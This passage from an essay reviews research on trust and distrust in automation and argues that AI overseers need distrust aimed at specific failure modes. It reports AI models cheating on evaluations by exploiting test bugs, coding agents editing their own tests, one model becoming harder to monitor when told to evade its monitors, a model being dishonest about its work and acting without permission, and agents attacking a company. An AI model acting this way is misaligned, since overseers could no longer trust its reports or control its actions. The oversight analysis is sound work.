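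Disuse could even keep a faulty system from improving, because the developers may need the hospital's films of children to repair it. The hospital can avoid both problems by running the system in the background, hiding its marks from clinicians so that no one relies on them, and later comparing the marks with the radiologists' final readings.

### From one component to its neighbours

When a car's adaptive cruise control fails, the driver may lose trust in that component alone or in the car's other automated systems as well. *Enhancing component specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design* (Lopez et al., 2022) calls these patterns component-specific trust and system-wide trust.

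Early experiments on how distrust spreads used simulated gauges. In *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, Keller and Rice (2009) asked 36 people to watch two gauges during a simulated drone flight. Each gauge had an automated aid, and the aids differed in reliability. Participants seemed to combine their experience of both aids into one estimate for the whole system. In *Applying the Compliance-Reliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task*, participants watched eight gauges, and one aid was right only 70% of the time. That aid lowered trust in the others, and lowered it more when it gave false alarms than when it missed faults.

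Rice, Winter and colleagues (2016), in *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?*, asked people to imagine failures. Ninety-four people read about a flight, and some of them were told that the oxygen masks had dropped by mistake. Another 120 read about a rental car, and some were told that the low-fuel light had come on when the tank was nearly full. Those who read about a failure also gave lower trust ratings to unrelated devices, such as the landing gear or the brakes. People who said they felt more negative when automation fails lost more trust in these devices, but age, gender and income did not predict this loss.

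*Using System-wide Trust Theory to Analyze Passenger Loss of Trust* found that, in a similar oxygen-mask scenario, trust in most of the other devices fell nearly as much as trust in the masks. However, Rice and colleagues used a scale from −3 (extreme distrust) to +3 (extreme trust), so someone whose rating of the landing gear fell from 2.5 to 1 would still trust it.

Losing trust in neighbouring devices can also be reasonable. Suppose one rental car in ten is badly maintained, and the fuel light fails in 20% of those cars but only 1% of the others. A failed light raises the chance that the car is badly maintained from 10% to 69%, which is a good reason to worry about the brakes. Treating the gauges as one is harder to defend, because participants could watch how each aid performed.

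C can apply the same reasoning to the hospital's chest X-ray software. If its developers also trained it without images of children, he has reason to doubt its results for children. If another company built it and tested it on children, the missed fractures give him almost no reason to doubt it.

More recent studies suggest that people readily generalise from one AI system to others. In four experiments reported in *Once One Fails, All Are Suspect* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an AI system's error made people doubt other AI systems more than a comparable human error made them doubt other humans, apparently because people think AI is inflexible and can't learn from its mistakes.

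The evidence on immoral behaviour is less consistent. Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2024) found in *The AI Double Standard* that after one assistant acted immorally, people thought worse of other assistants of the same kind. In the first study, this was equally true of AI and human assistants. In the second, which had 684 participants and gave the assistant a name, the effect persisted for AI but not for humans.

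People generalise about each other too. McCombs School of Business' *For Consumers, Distrust Outweighs Trust* describes 21 studies with nearly 12,000 participants, in which one experience of kept or broken trust affected how much people trusted someone else.

Distrust doesn't always spread from a person to the AI system working alongside them. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026), 157 people played students planning their courses with a human adviser. When the adviser overlooked an invalid course, participants trusted the adviser less, but their trust in the AI assistant did not change significantly. *Evaluative Dynamics of AI Integration and Expert Performance under Epistemic Dependence* (2026) reports the same pattern among 219 people, in fields with different stakes. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, though, the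 AI was always right when it intervened, so participants had direct evidence in its favour, whereas passengers who imagined the failed oxygen masks had no such evidence about the landing gear.

### Abandoning an algorithm after an error

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to avoid an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even if it performs better than the alternative. The idea is associated with a 2015 study by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) describes it as a larger fall in trust after a few visible errors than the evidence warrants.

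Using a system less because it makes more errors can be reasonable. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, 577 people could use an AI system to make diagrams, and it failed on 10%, 30% or 50% of them. People who saw more errors used it less, as they should if they can do the work themselves. Failures on easy diagrams did not reduce use significantly more than failures on hard ones, even though failing at an easy task can make a system look incompetent.

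Biswas and colleagues measured how much people's beliefs about an AI's accuracy changed as 240 participants did three tasks with what they believed was one AI system. The AI was right 30% of the time at checking grammar, 60% at planning trips and 90% at answering questions about pictures. Each task had ten trials. In each trial, participants either answered themselves or let the AI answer, then saw both the AI's answer and the correct one, and estimated the chance that the AI would be right next time.

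Their estimates moved in the right direction, but only about half as far as Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs, would require. This is the opposite of the overreaction that algorithm aversion implies. However, the figure combines responses to successes and failures, so people could still have responded more strongly to failures. Slow updating would make distrust last longer after a system was fixed and delay distrust of a system that had begun to fail.

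Participants also carried beliefs from one task to the next. An estimate of the AI's accuracy that was ten points lower at the end of one task predicted an estimate about three points lower at the start of another. When Biswas and colleagues left participants' own earlier estimates out of the analysis, the AI's actual accuracy on the previous task also predicted the new estimate. The order of the tasks was random, so this suggests that experience with the AI caused some of the carry-over, rather than just general optimism or pessimism about AI.

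Biswas and colleagues count any carry-over of distrust from one task to another as irrational, which seems too strict. Bad grammar checking is some evidence about an unfamiliar system's general quality, but it becomes a poor reason to doubt the system on a new task once a person has seen it do that task well.

In one experiment, people who thought the AI was less accurate let it answer less often. They still saw what it would have said, so they could find out if they were wrong about its accuracy. Someone who ignores a chatbot at work does not see its answers and cannot correct their opinion this way.

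### Suspicion between AI agents

*Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) studied a similar problem in language models. Three copies of a model played a series of escape games with a scripted partner. Each player could solve one of four puzzles and could pay a coin to check another player's puzzle. The group then needed a volunteer to submit a password combining all four answers. A wrong password eliminated the volunteer, and if nobody volunteered, the game eliminated a player at random.

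Chen measured trust by the amount of checking. The comparison group was copies of the same model that remembered nothing from earlier games and so, like clinician B, had no record to go on. The table gives approximate checks per game, calculated by multiplying Chen's average number of checks by the share aimed at the partner.

| Model | Partner's history | Checks on the partner | Checks on the others |
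|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Not remembered | 1.2 | 3.7 |
| | Always right | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| | Wrong in the first game | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Not remembered | 1.3 | 4.0 |
| | Always right | 0.5 | 1.7 |
| | Wrong in the first game | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.1 | Not remembered | 0.2 | 2.6 |
| | Always right | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| | Wrong in the first game | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Not remembered | 0.1 | 2.6 |
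| | Always right | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| | Wrong in the first game | 0.8 | 2.0 |

After a partner failed once early on, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro checked that partner more than they would have checked a stranger, which is the closest thing here to distrust. Opus checked the partner less than it would have checked a stranger but more than a partner with a perfect record, so it showed only reduced trust.

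Chen concludes that GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro concentrated on the culprit, while Opus and Sonnet became more suspicious of the whole team. Chen bases this on the share of checks aimed at the partner, but Gemini 3.1 Pro had the largest increase in the number of checks on players who had not failed, and Sonnet had no increase. With only five to ten runs per condition with memory, none of these differences between models is reliable. Wider checking may also have been reasonable, because the players never saw who had made a mistake and had to infer it from conflicting answers or from a volunteer's elimination.

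Sonnet and Opus also aimed more of their later checks at the partner when its failures came close together, though the total number of checks hardly differed. Sonnet aimed 57% of its later checks at the partner when the partner failed in the first two games, and 24% when it failed in the first and fifth. The figures for Opus were 53% and 37%.

Chen suggests that two failures in a row form a simple story that the partner is unreliable. They could also be better evidence of a lasting fault. Part of the gap comes from the averages, because the one for scattered failures includes three games played before the second failure. Opus was an exception to the pattern when the partner failed in games four and five. It aimed only 27% of its checks at the partner, but that average includes three games before any failure. These results describe particular models in an artificial game and don't show that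 clinicians would react the same way to clustered errors.

### Ending distrust

C's distrust should end if the system no longer has the fault that caused it. Evidence that the fault is gone therefore has to concern the contract that the system broke. Biswas and colleagues suggest showing users a running record, such as eight verified answers out of ten, but they did not test this. A record that mixed several tasks could hide the one that had failed.

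C also needs to know what went wrong and what the developers changed. Kim and colleagues cite 2003 work by Dzindolet and co-authors in which feedback about a system's limitations and errors helped people avoid both over-reliance and disuse. C could use an explanation to choose films for a new test, but would still need the test because a repair can fail or introduce a new fault.

The hospital should test the repaired version on films from its own X-ray machine, excluding any the developers used for the repair. If only twenty children with fractures come in each year, it will also need old films with known diagnoses.

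The hospital should also decide before the test what result would end the extra checks. A test that good systems often fail would prolong unwarranted distrust. If the contract is to catch 95% of fractures, catching all 59 in a test of 59 is strong enough evidence, but a system that catches 99% would have only a 55% chance of passing. A test of 124 fractures that allowed up to two misses would set about the same standard of evidence, and that system would pass it 87% of the time.

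The condition could read: "Radiologists will stop rereading children's films if the repaired version misses no more than two of these 124 fractures. They will start again if it later misses three in any ten, or if the developers change the model." This rule would keep C from raising the standard after each good result and the developers from declaring the problem solved based on adult films. C may still feel uneasy when the system passes, but the hospital can end the extra checks anyway and keep comparing the system's marks with the final diagnoses so that he can see whether his unease has any basis.

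## Distrust of specific failure modes in the oversight of AI

A hospital that retests a repaired X-ray system knows which fault it is looking for. People who oversee AI systems often know less. They have a stream of outputs, some of them wrong, and too little time to check them all. The case for saying that they need distrust as well as trust goes like this:

1. Overseers can't check every output carefully.
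2. Failures are unevenly distributed. A system breaks some contracts much more often than others, and breaks them more often in some circumstances.
3. An overall level of trust doesn't tell an overseer where to look.
4. Overseers therefore need beliefs about which contracts a system breaks, and when.
5. Such beliefs are distrust if they lead overseers to withhold reliance or take precautions, so good oversight requires distrust of specific failure modes.

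### Too many outputs to check

*Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration*, a review by Ahmed, Anni and Rony (2026), describes the same shortage of attention in several fields. Frequent warnings make medical staff less responsive to the critical ones. Researchers and teachers who face a growing volume of AI output may rubber-stamp it. Explanations can add to the burden, because people also have to read and judge them. The review doesn't measure how common these problems are, but the argument depends only on people having a limited capacity for careful attention.

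Software can review far more AI output than people can. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with its model GPT-6 Astra, says that the company monitors all outside use in which the model operates tools. But somebody still has to investigate what a monitor flags. Suppose a system produces 1,000 outputs, 30 of them faulty, and a monitor flags 95% of the faulty ones and 10% of the good ones. It will flag about 125 outputs, 97 of which are good. An overseer with time for 100 careful checks can't check all the flagged outputs, let alone the unflagged ones.

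So the first premise is true of careful checks by people. Automated monitoring makes it easier to choose what to check, but the monitor can fail in ways an overseer needs to know about.

### A hundred checks on a coding agent

Suppose those 1,000 outputs come from a coding agent, an AI system that writes and changes software, and there is no monitor. In 100 of the tasks, the agent can edit the tests that decide whether its code works, and these tasks produce 20 of the 30 faulty outputs. The overseer has time to check 100 outputs, and a check always finds a fault if there is one.

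The agent is right 97% of the time overall, but its fault rate is 20% on the 100 tasks in which it could edit its own tests and about 1.1% elsewhere. If she checks 100 outputs at random, she finds three faults on average, compared with 20 if she checks those 100 tasks.

Checking one group can help her even if she isn't certain it's the right one. Suppose the tasks come in ten groups of 100, and she checks one whole group. She finds 20 faults if she picks the right group, and 1.1 on average if she picks any other. If she chooses a group at random, she has a one-in-ten chance of picking the right one and finds three faults on average, the same as if she checked 100 random outputs. Any evidence that improves those odds helps. But if she is confidently wrong, she finds fewer faults than someone who picks outputs at random.

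Her advantage also depends on the faults being concentrated in certain groups. If they were spread evenly, every group of 100 would contain three, and beliefs about particular groups would not help her. Participants in Peters and Scharlau's experiment were in this position because the wrong advice they received followed no pattern.

She should also consider how much harm each fault does. Checking an ordinary task is as valuable as checking a test-editing task if faults in the ordinary task do 18 times as much damage. Real reviewers can also miss faults even when they check the right tasks. Signal detection theory measures their ability to recognise faults, which is separate from the choice of where to look.

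### Why some checks should stay random

An overseer who checks only the test-editing tasks will never find the other ten faults. Suppose all ten come from a failure mode that nobody has listed, such as mishandling time zones. The table shows what happens if she moves some of her checks to a random sample of the other 900 tasks, assuming every batch of 1,000 has the same mix of tasks and faults.

| Checks on test-editing tasks | Random checks on the rest | Test-editing faults found per batch | Chance of finding a time-zone fault within ten batches |
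|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 20 | 0% |
| 90 | 10 | 18 | 67% |
| 80 | 20 | 16 | 90% |

When she makes ten of her checks at random, she catches two fewer known faults per batch, and the random checks rarely find anything. But once she finds one time-zone fault, she can search for others like it, so a single discovery may help her catch many more. Random checks also show her whether the agent has become worse at ordinary tasks, and good results can keep her from becoming suspicious of work that the agent does well.

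Checks on single outputs can still miss failures that develop over time. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, argue that many serious failures look like normal operation, involve several components, and build up over repeated use. For example, an agent may store a false claim in its memory and treat it as established knowledge weeks later. Each output might look reasonable on its own. The paper offers a framework and no new data, so it doesn't show how common such failures are. But an overseer who takes such failures seriously would reserve some checks for whole sessions.

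### Cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol

A test from June 2026 bears on whether the failures of real systems are concentrated in this way. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time, with length measured by how long a skilled person would need. The result depended mainly on how METR scored cheating, which it defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested in the same setup.

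| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't regard any of these figures as robust. Discarding the cheating attempts left it with no data for several of the long tasks, so it must have detected cheating in every attempt at those tasks. This is some evidence that cheating is concentrated in certain tasks, although METR's tasks are not a sample of ordinary programming work.

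The results cast doubt on the contract that the model will solve a task within the rules set for it. They are much weaker evidence of whether it can write good software, because a model may cheat on a task it could have solved honestly. Based on other test scores and the long-term trend, METR thought the model's abilities were not far beyond those of other leading models.

An overseer could reasonably look more closely at tasks that an agent can pass without solving. But she shouldn't copy METR's cheating rate into her own estimates, since METR believes the prompts and the exact wording of instructions can affect that rate. OpenAI also had the right to review and approve the post. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

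METR found it reassuring that the misbehaviour was fairly obvious and that OpenAI had reported incidents of its own. It says it could become more concerned if later models showed far fewer faults, because they might have learned to avoid detection. The number of faults reviewers see is the number that exist multiplied by the share they detect. If they found 16 faults in one version of a model and eight in the next, the newer version might have half as many faults. But both versions might instead have 20, with reviewers detecting 80% of them in the first and 40% in the second. This is a practical example of the difficulty with models that can keep a contract when examined but don't in ordinary use.

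### Reduced monitorability in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's September 2026 report on GPT-6 Astra contains both good and bad news about oversight. OpenAI found that Astra's monitorability was lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's, meaning that monitors could less reliably detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from its actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. The report's findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade its monitors.

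Astra did better than Sol on tests of alignment, which measure whether a model behaves as people intend. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour. It was also better at respecting security limits and staying within its assigned scope.

OpenAI's findings cast doubt on the contract that Astra's written reasoning will reveal any misbehaviour, but they make it less doubtful than it was with Sol that the model will stay within its authorised limits. An overseer who combined these findings into one trust score might conclude that little had changed. If she considered them separately, she would rely less on the written reasoning and examine the model's actions more closely. OpenAI likewise says that it needs ways to audit alignment beyond examining the chain of thought.

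The two contracts aren't independent, though. If the flags in the simulation depended partly on written reasoning, part of the improvement could reflect poorer detection. That could explain the whole difference only if monitors missed misbehaviour much more often in Astra than in Sol. Tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring don't show that this happens in ordinary work, so a real improvement in behaviour remains quite plausible.

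### What a single trust score leaves out

An overall level of trust can help an overseer decide how many checks to make, since an agent with 300 faults in 1,000 outputs needs more checks than one with 30. But two agents that are both right 97% of the time may need checks in different places.

Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026) ran into this problem in *CRiDiT*, when they built a test system around a chatbot. The system scored how much the user trusted the chatbot and how trustworthy the chatbot was, and it reported over-trust or under-trust if the scores differed by more than a small margin. Fifteen people used it for hiring, financial or legal tasks, in 144 recorded steps. They did not know that a researcher was choosing when to introduce and correct faults.

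The system reported under-trust at the start of every session, before the user had seen an answer. The researchers had taken the chatbot's starting score, 0.925, from a test of general knowledge, while users started at an average of 0.658. The difference did not show whether users were wrong to doubt the chatbot's legal or financial work. If a user found the reasoning sound but the sources weak, the system could only raise or lower the whole score.

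Ding and colleagues conclude that such a system should compare the evidence behind the two numbers, because the gap between them doesn't show where a problem lies. Their study is small, and the chatbot's score depended on researchers' judgements, so it is better evidence about this design than about people in general. But the gap would have this limitation even if the scores were perfectly accurate.

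The system also showed a general reminder to verify the output whenever it detected over-trust. When this reminder appeared alone, the estimate of the user's trust stayed the same in 21 of 26 cases.

An overseer who can check only 100 of 1,000 outputs needs some idea of where the faults are, unless she chooses at random or only by what is at stake. Paaßen and colleagues describe a proposal by Mayo that people keep an open mind, putting accuracy first and pausing before they accept or reject information. This could make distrustful people less likely to reject correct information. But people who know little about a subject gain little from pausing, and the overseer can't pause over all 1,000 outputs.

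### Whether this is only finely graded trust

Haritz, Krone and Liebig (2026), in *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education*, say that users need to know what a system can do, when it is likely to succeed and where its failure modes lie. The argument for distrust reaches a similar conclusion, but they present theirs as a requirement for calibrated trust. A critic of that argument could say that "trust" is the right word, and that an overseer needs only sufficiently fine-grained trust.

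This idea is old in research on automation. John Lee and Katrina See's *Trust in Automation* (2004) uses "specificity" for how far a person's trust distinguishes between the parts or functions of a system, and between situations. The overseer of the coding agent would have high trust in its ordinary work and low trust in its work when it can edit its tests. She could rank the groups of tasks by trust and start checking with the least trusted. She would make the same 100 checks and find the same 20 faults without using the concept of distrust.

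This correctly describes how the overseer should distribute her checks. It is less satisfactory as a guide to what she should do next, because low trust can come from bad evidence or from having none. Suppose the agent is about to move customer records between databases for the first time. She has little trust in it for this work either.

| | Tasks with editable tests | Moving customer records |
|---|---|---|
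| Evidence | 20 faults in 100 tasks | None |
| Level of trust | Low | Low |
| Sensible next step | Stop the agent from editing the tests | Try it on copies of old records with known results |
| What would end the precaution | A change to the agent, followed by good results | Good results |

Trying the agent on another hundred tasks with editable tests would mostly confirm what she knows. If she stops it from editing tests, it can no longer turn a failure into a pass that way, so many of those faults should show up as failed tests. She can then use her checks elsewhere. The restriction has a drawback, since programmers sometimes have good reasons to change a test, but she has evidence that it is justified. She has no similar evidence for restricting the agent's work on databases.

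Overseers who don't know how a model behaves need to test it, but once they believe it behaves badly, they need to restrict it or add safeguards. OpenAI did the latter in September 2026 when it decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by thezvi, quotes a report in The Wall Street Journal that the model had become worse than its predecessor in two respects: it was not always honest with users about what it had or hadn't done, and it sometimes pressed on with a task without asking permission. OpenAI had tested the model and disliked the results, and it hoped to train the same base model further.

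However, ignorance is also a reason for restriction when a first mistake could be disastrous. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the company can't yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm, so it trains its most advanced models without live internet access. It depends more on such barriers during training because alignment is less certain then. OpenAI also had experience that gave it reason for distrust, since its agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July. But the barriers would make sense even for a new model that nobody suspected. They also make testing safer, so restriction and testing aren't always alternatives.

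A defender of graded trust could give a better answer by recording how much evidence supports each level of trust, as subjective logic does when it separates disbelief from uncertainty. The overseer would then record substantial disbelief in the coding agent for tasks with editable tests and almost complete uncertainty about it for databases. This would guide the overseer well, but it would work because it represents negative belief separately, which is most of what a proponent of distrust wants.

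Overseers therefore have to distinguish evidence of failure from a lack of evidence, and the term "low trust" doesn't do so by itself. They need distrust if it means a negative belief that leads to precautions, but they don't necessarily need to feel suspicious. Researchers who prefer to speak of specific, well-evidenced trust wouldn't necessarily oversee anything differently, so the remaining disagreement is largely about words.

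### Distrust as a rule of the institution

An overseer may know where a system fails and still lack the time or authority to intervene. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act partly addresses this by requiring providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them. Overseers must be able to understand a system's capacities and limitations, and to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse an output, and to stop the system.

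These duties don't apply yet. In July 2026 the National Law Review reported that an amendment had moved the start of the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in areas such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products.

Awareness of automation bias resembles the general warnings that have had mixed results in experiments. An overseer who has it knows that she may be too trusting, but not about what. The duty concerning a system's limitations comes closer to directing her distrust at specific failures, provided that the developer states those limitations precisely. The power to override is of little use if the overseer has no time to use it. Kasneci and Kasneci likewise say that human review can be merely nominal when reviewers lack time, evidence or authority.

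In *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the legal scholar Johann Laux argues that institutions should also be wary of the people who oversee AI, because they may be incompetent or have bad incentives. He also argues that the AI Act gives little guidance on making oversight effective. Democracies have long dealt with fallible officials by building distrust into their institutions, and Laux proposes six principles for doing the same with the human oversight of AI.

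His proposal shifts distrust from the machine to the person who checks it, but that distrust can be just as specific. One possible failure mode is that an overseer approves everything late on a Friday. Her employer could check for this by slipping outputs with known faults into her queue. This check doesn't require a low opinion of her character, and it needn't insult her if she knows about it and understands its purpose.

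### Safety cases

Developers can also require an argument for safety before work continues. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed a related rule for training its most advanced models with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for what it does.

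OpenAI wrote that structured safety documentation "should be required" before any such training run continues. It aspired to make this documentation a full safety case but doubted that it could yet match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. In November it said it had introduced safety cases. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of a finished model.

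Under a rule like this, a lack of evidence is enough to stop a run, even if nobody distrusts the model. The company is adopting a presumption of the sort Ullmann-Margalit describes, a default for people who don't have sufficient reasons either way. This is sensible when a failure could be serious, but it gives no guidance on which failure to look for.

Another part of the proposal comes closer to specific distrust. 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* that a member of another team must look for holes in the safety case, assess the risk separately, and present both in a dissent report. The training team must respond to it. Each senior leader who reviews the case can veto the run. Training also pauses automatically if nobody responds in time to a high-priority alert.

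A team that wants to continue training has a reason to find its own evidence convincing, so it helps to assign someone else to doubt it. This dissenter is more useful if she names a specific flaw, for example that the monitor has never been tested on tasks longer than an hour. If she writes only that the model might be dangerous, the team learns nothing. Neither she nor the leaders with a veto are fully independent, because they work for the company whose work she is criticising.

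OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes the plan for one of them, Apollo Research, which will examine four claims about whether models subvert their developers' safeguards:

- Training did not give models an incentive for subversion.
- Strong tests do not bring it out.
- Models have not attempted it during use inside the company.
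- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

Each claim could be false while the others are true, so the list is more useful than a general verdict on whether the model is safe. It also shows how one weakness can undermine other evidence. If monitors couldn't detect the reasoning behind subversion, a record showing no attempts would be less reassuring. Apollo plans to publish its conclusions, and OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information but not findings that are merely unfavourable. thezvi welcomes the arrangement but argues that it falls short of an earlier promise by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to give outside evaluators the same access as employees.

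OpenAI has since suggested making one contract a condition of further progress. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, want shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing a limit. The criteria for the first limit would centre on monitorability because OpenAI finds that monitoring becomes harder as models become more capable. The proposal doesn't settle who would enforce the limits.

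### Remedies for too much trust

If overseers need to know when not to rely on a system, they also need ways to reduce excessive reliance. Researchers have long distinguished misuse (too much trust) from disuse (too little). Ding and colleagues say that the remedies developed since that distinction was drawn have been "weighted toward disuse", and that methods for reducing reliance have mostly come from outside research on trust. This is an informed opinion from the discussion of their results, as they did not count the remedies.

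Their own test system had the problem they describe. Its designers had adopted explanation and correction, which earlier researchers had recommended for restoring trust after a failure. The system was supposed to offer explanations when users trusted the chatbot too much, but on three of the four occasions when it gave these users additional explanation, their trust rose. Correcting the chatbot's answers narrowed the gap between trust and trustworthiness on all six occasions, mainly because the researchers counted a correction as evidence that the chatbot had become more trustworthy. Users' trust also rose on half of those occasions.

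These numbers are too small to show which remedy works. They do illustrate that a method for winning back trust can be wrong for someone who already trusts too much. Correcting an error is worthwhile either way, but it doesn't teach the user where the next one is likely to be.

Over-reliance can also grow without any single bad decision. Kasneci and Kasneci use the term "calibration debt" for a growing gap between how much people rely on a system and how much reliance independent evidence would justify. People are more likely to stop checking after hundreds of satisfactory answers, and severe failures may be too rare to make them start again. At a fault rate of 1.1%, the overseer of the coding agent would encounter no faults in forty ordinary tasks about 64% of the time.

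To keep reliance in line with the evidence, Kasneci and Kasneci recommend that high-stakes systems link factual claims to their sources and show how uncertain their answers are. They also want users to justify their decisions in their own words, and to go through extra steps that make them think before they take high-impact actions.

They separately recommend limiting what AI agents may do according to the risk, because an agent's mistakes can turn directly into harmful actions. The agent can carry out low-risk actions by itself, a person has to confirm medium-risk actions after seeing the evidence, and high-risk actions need independent verification. The coding agent might be free to correct spelling in comments but need the overseer's approval to change a test. Before it moved any customer records, a second person would have to compare a trial run with the originals.
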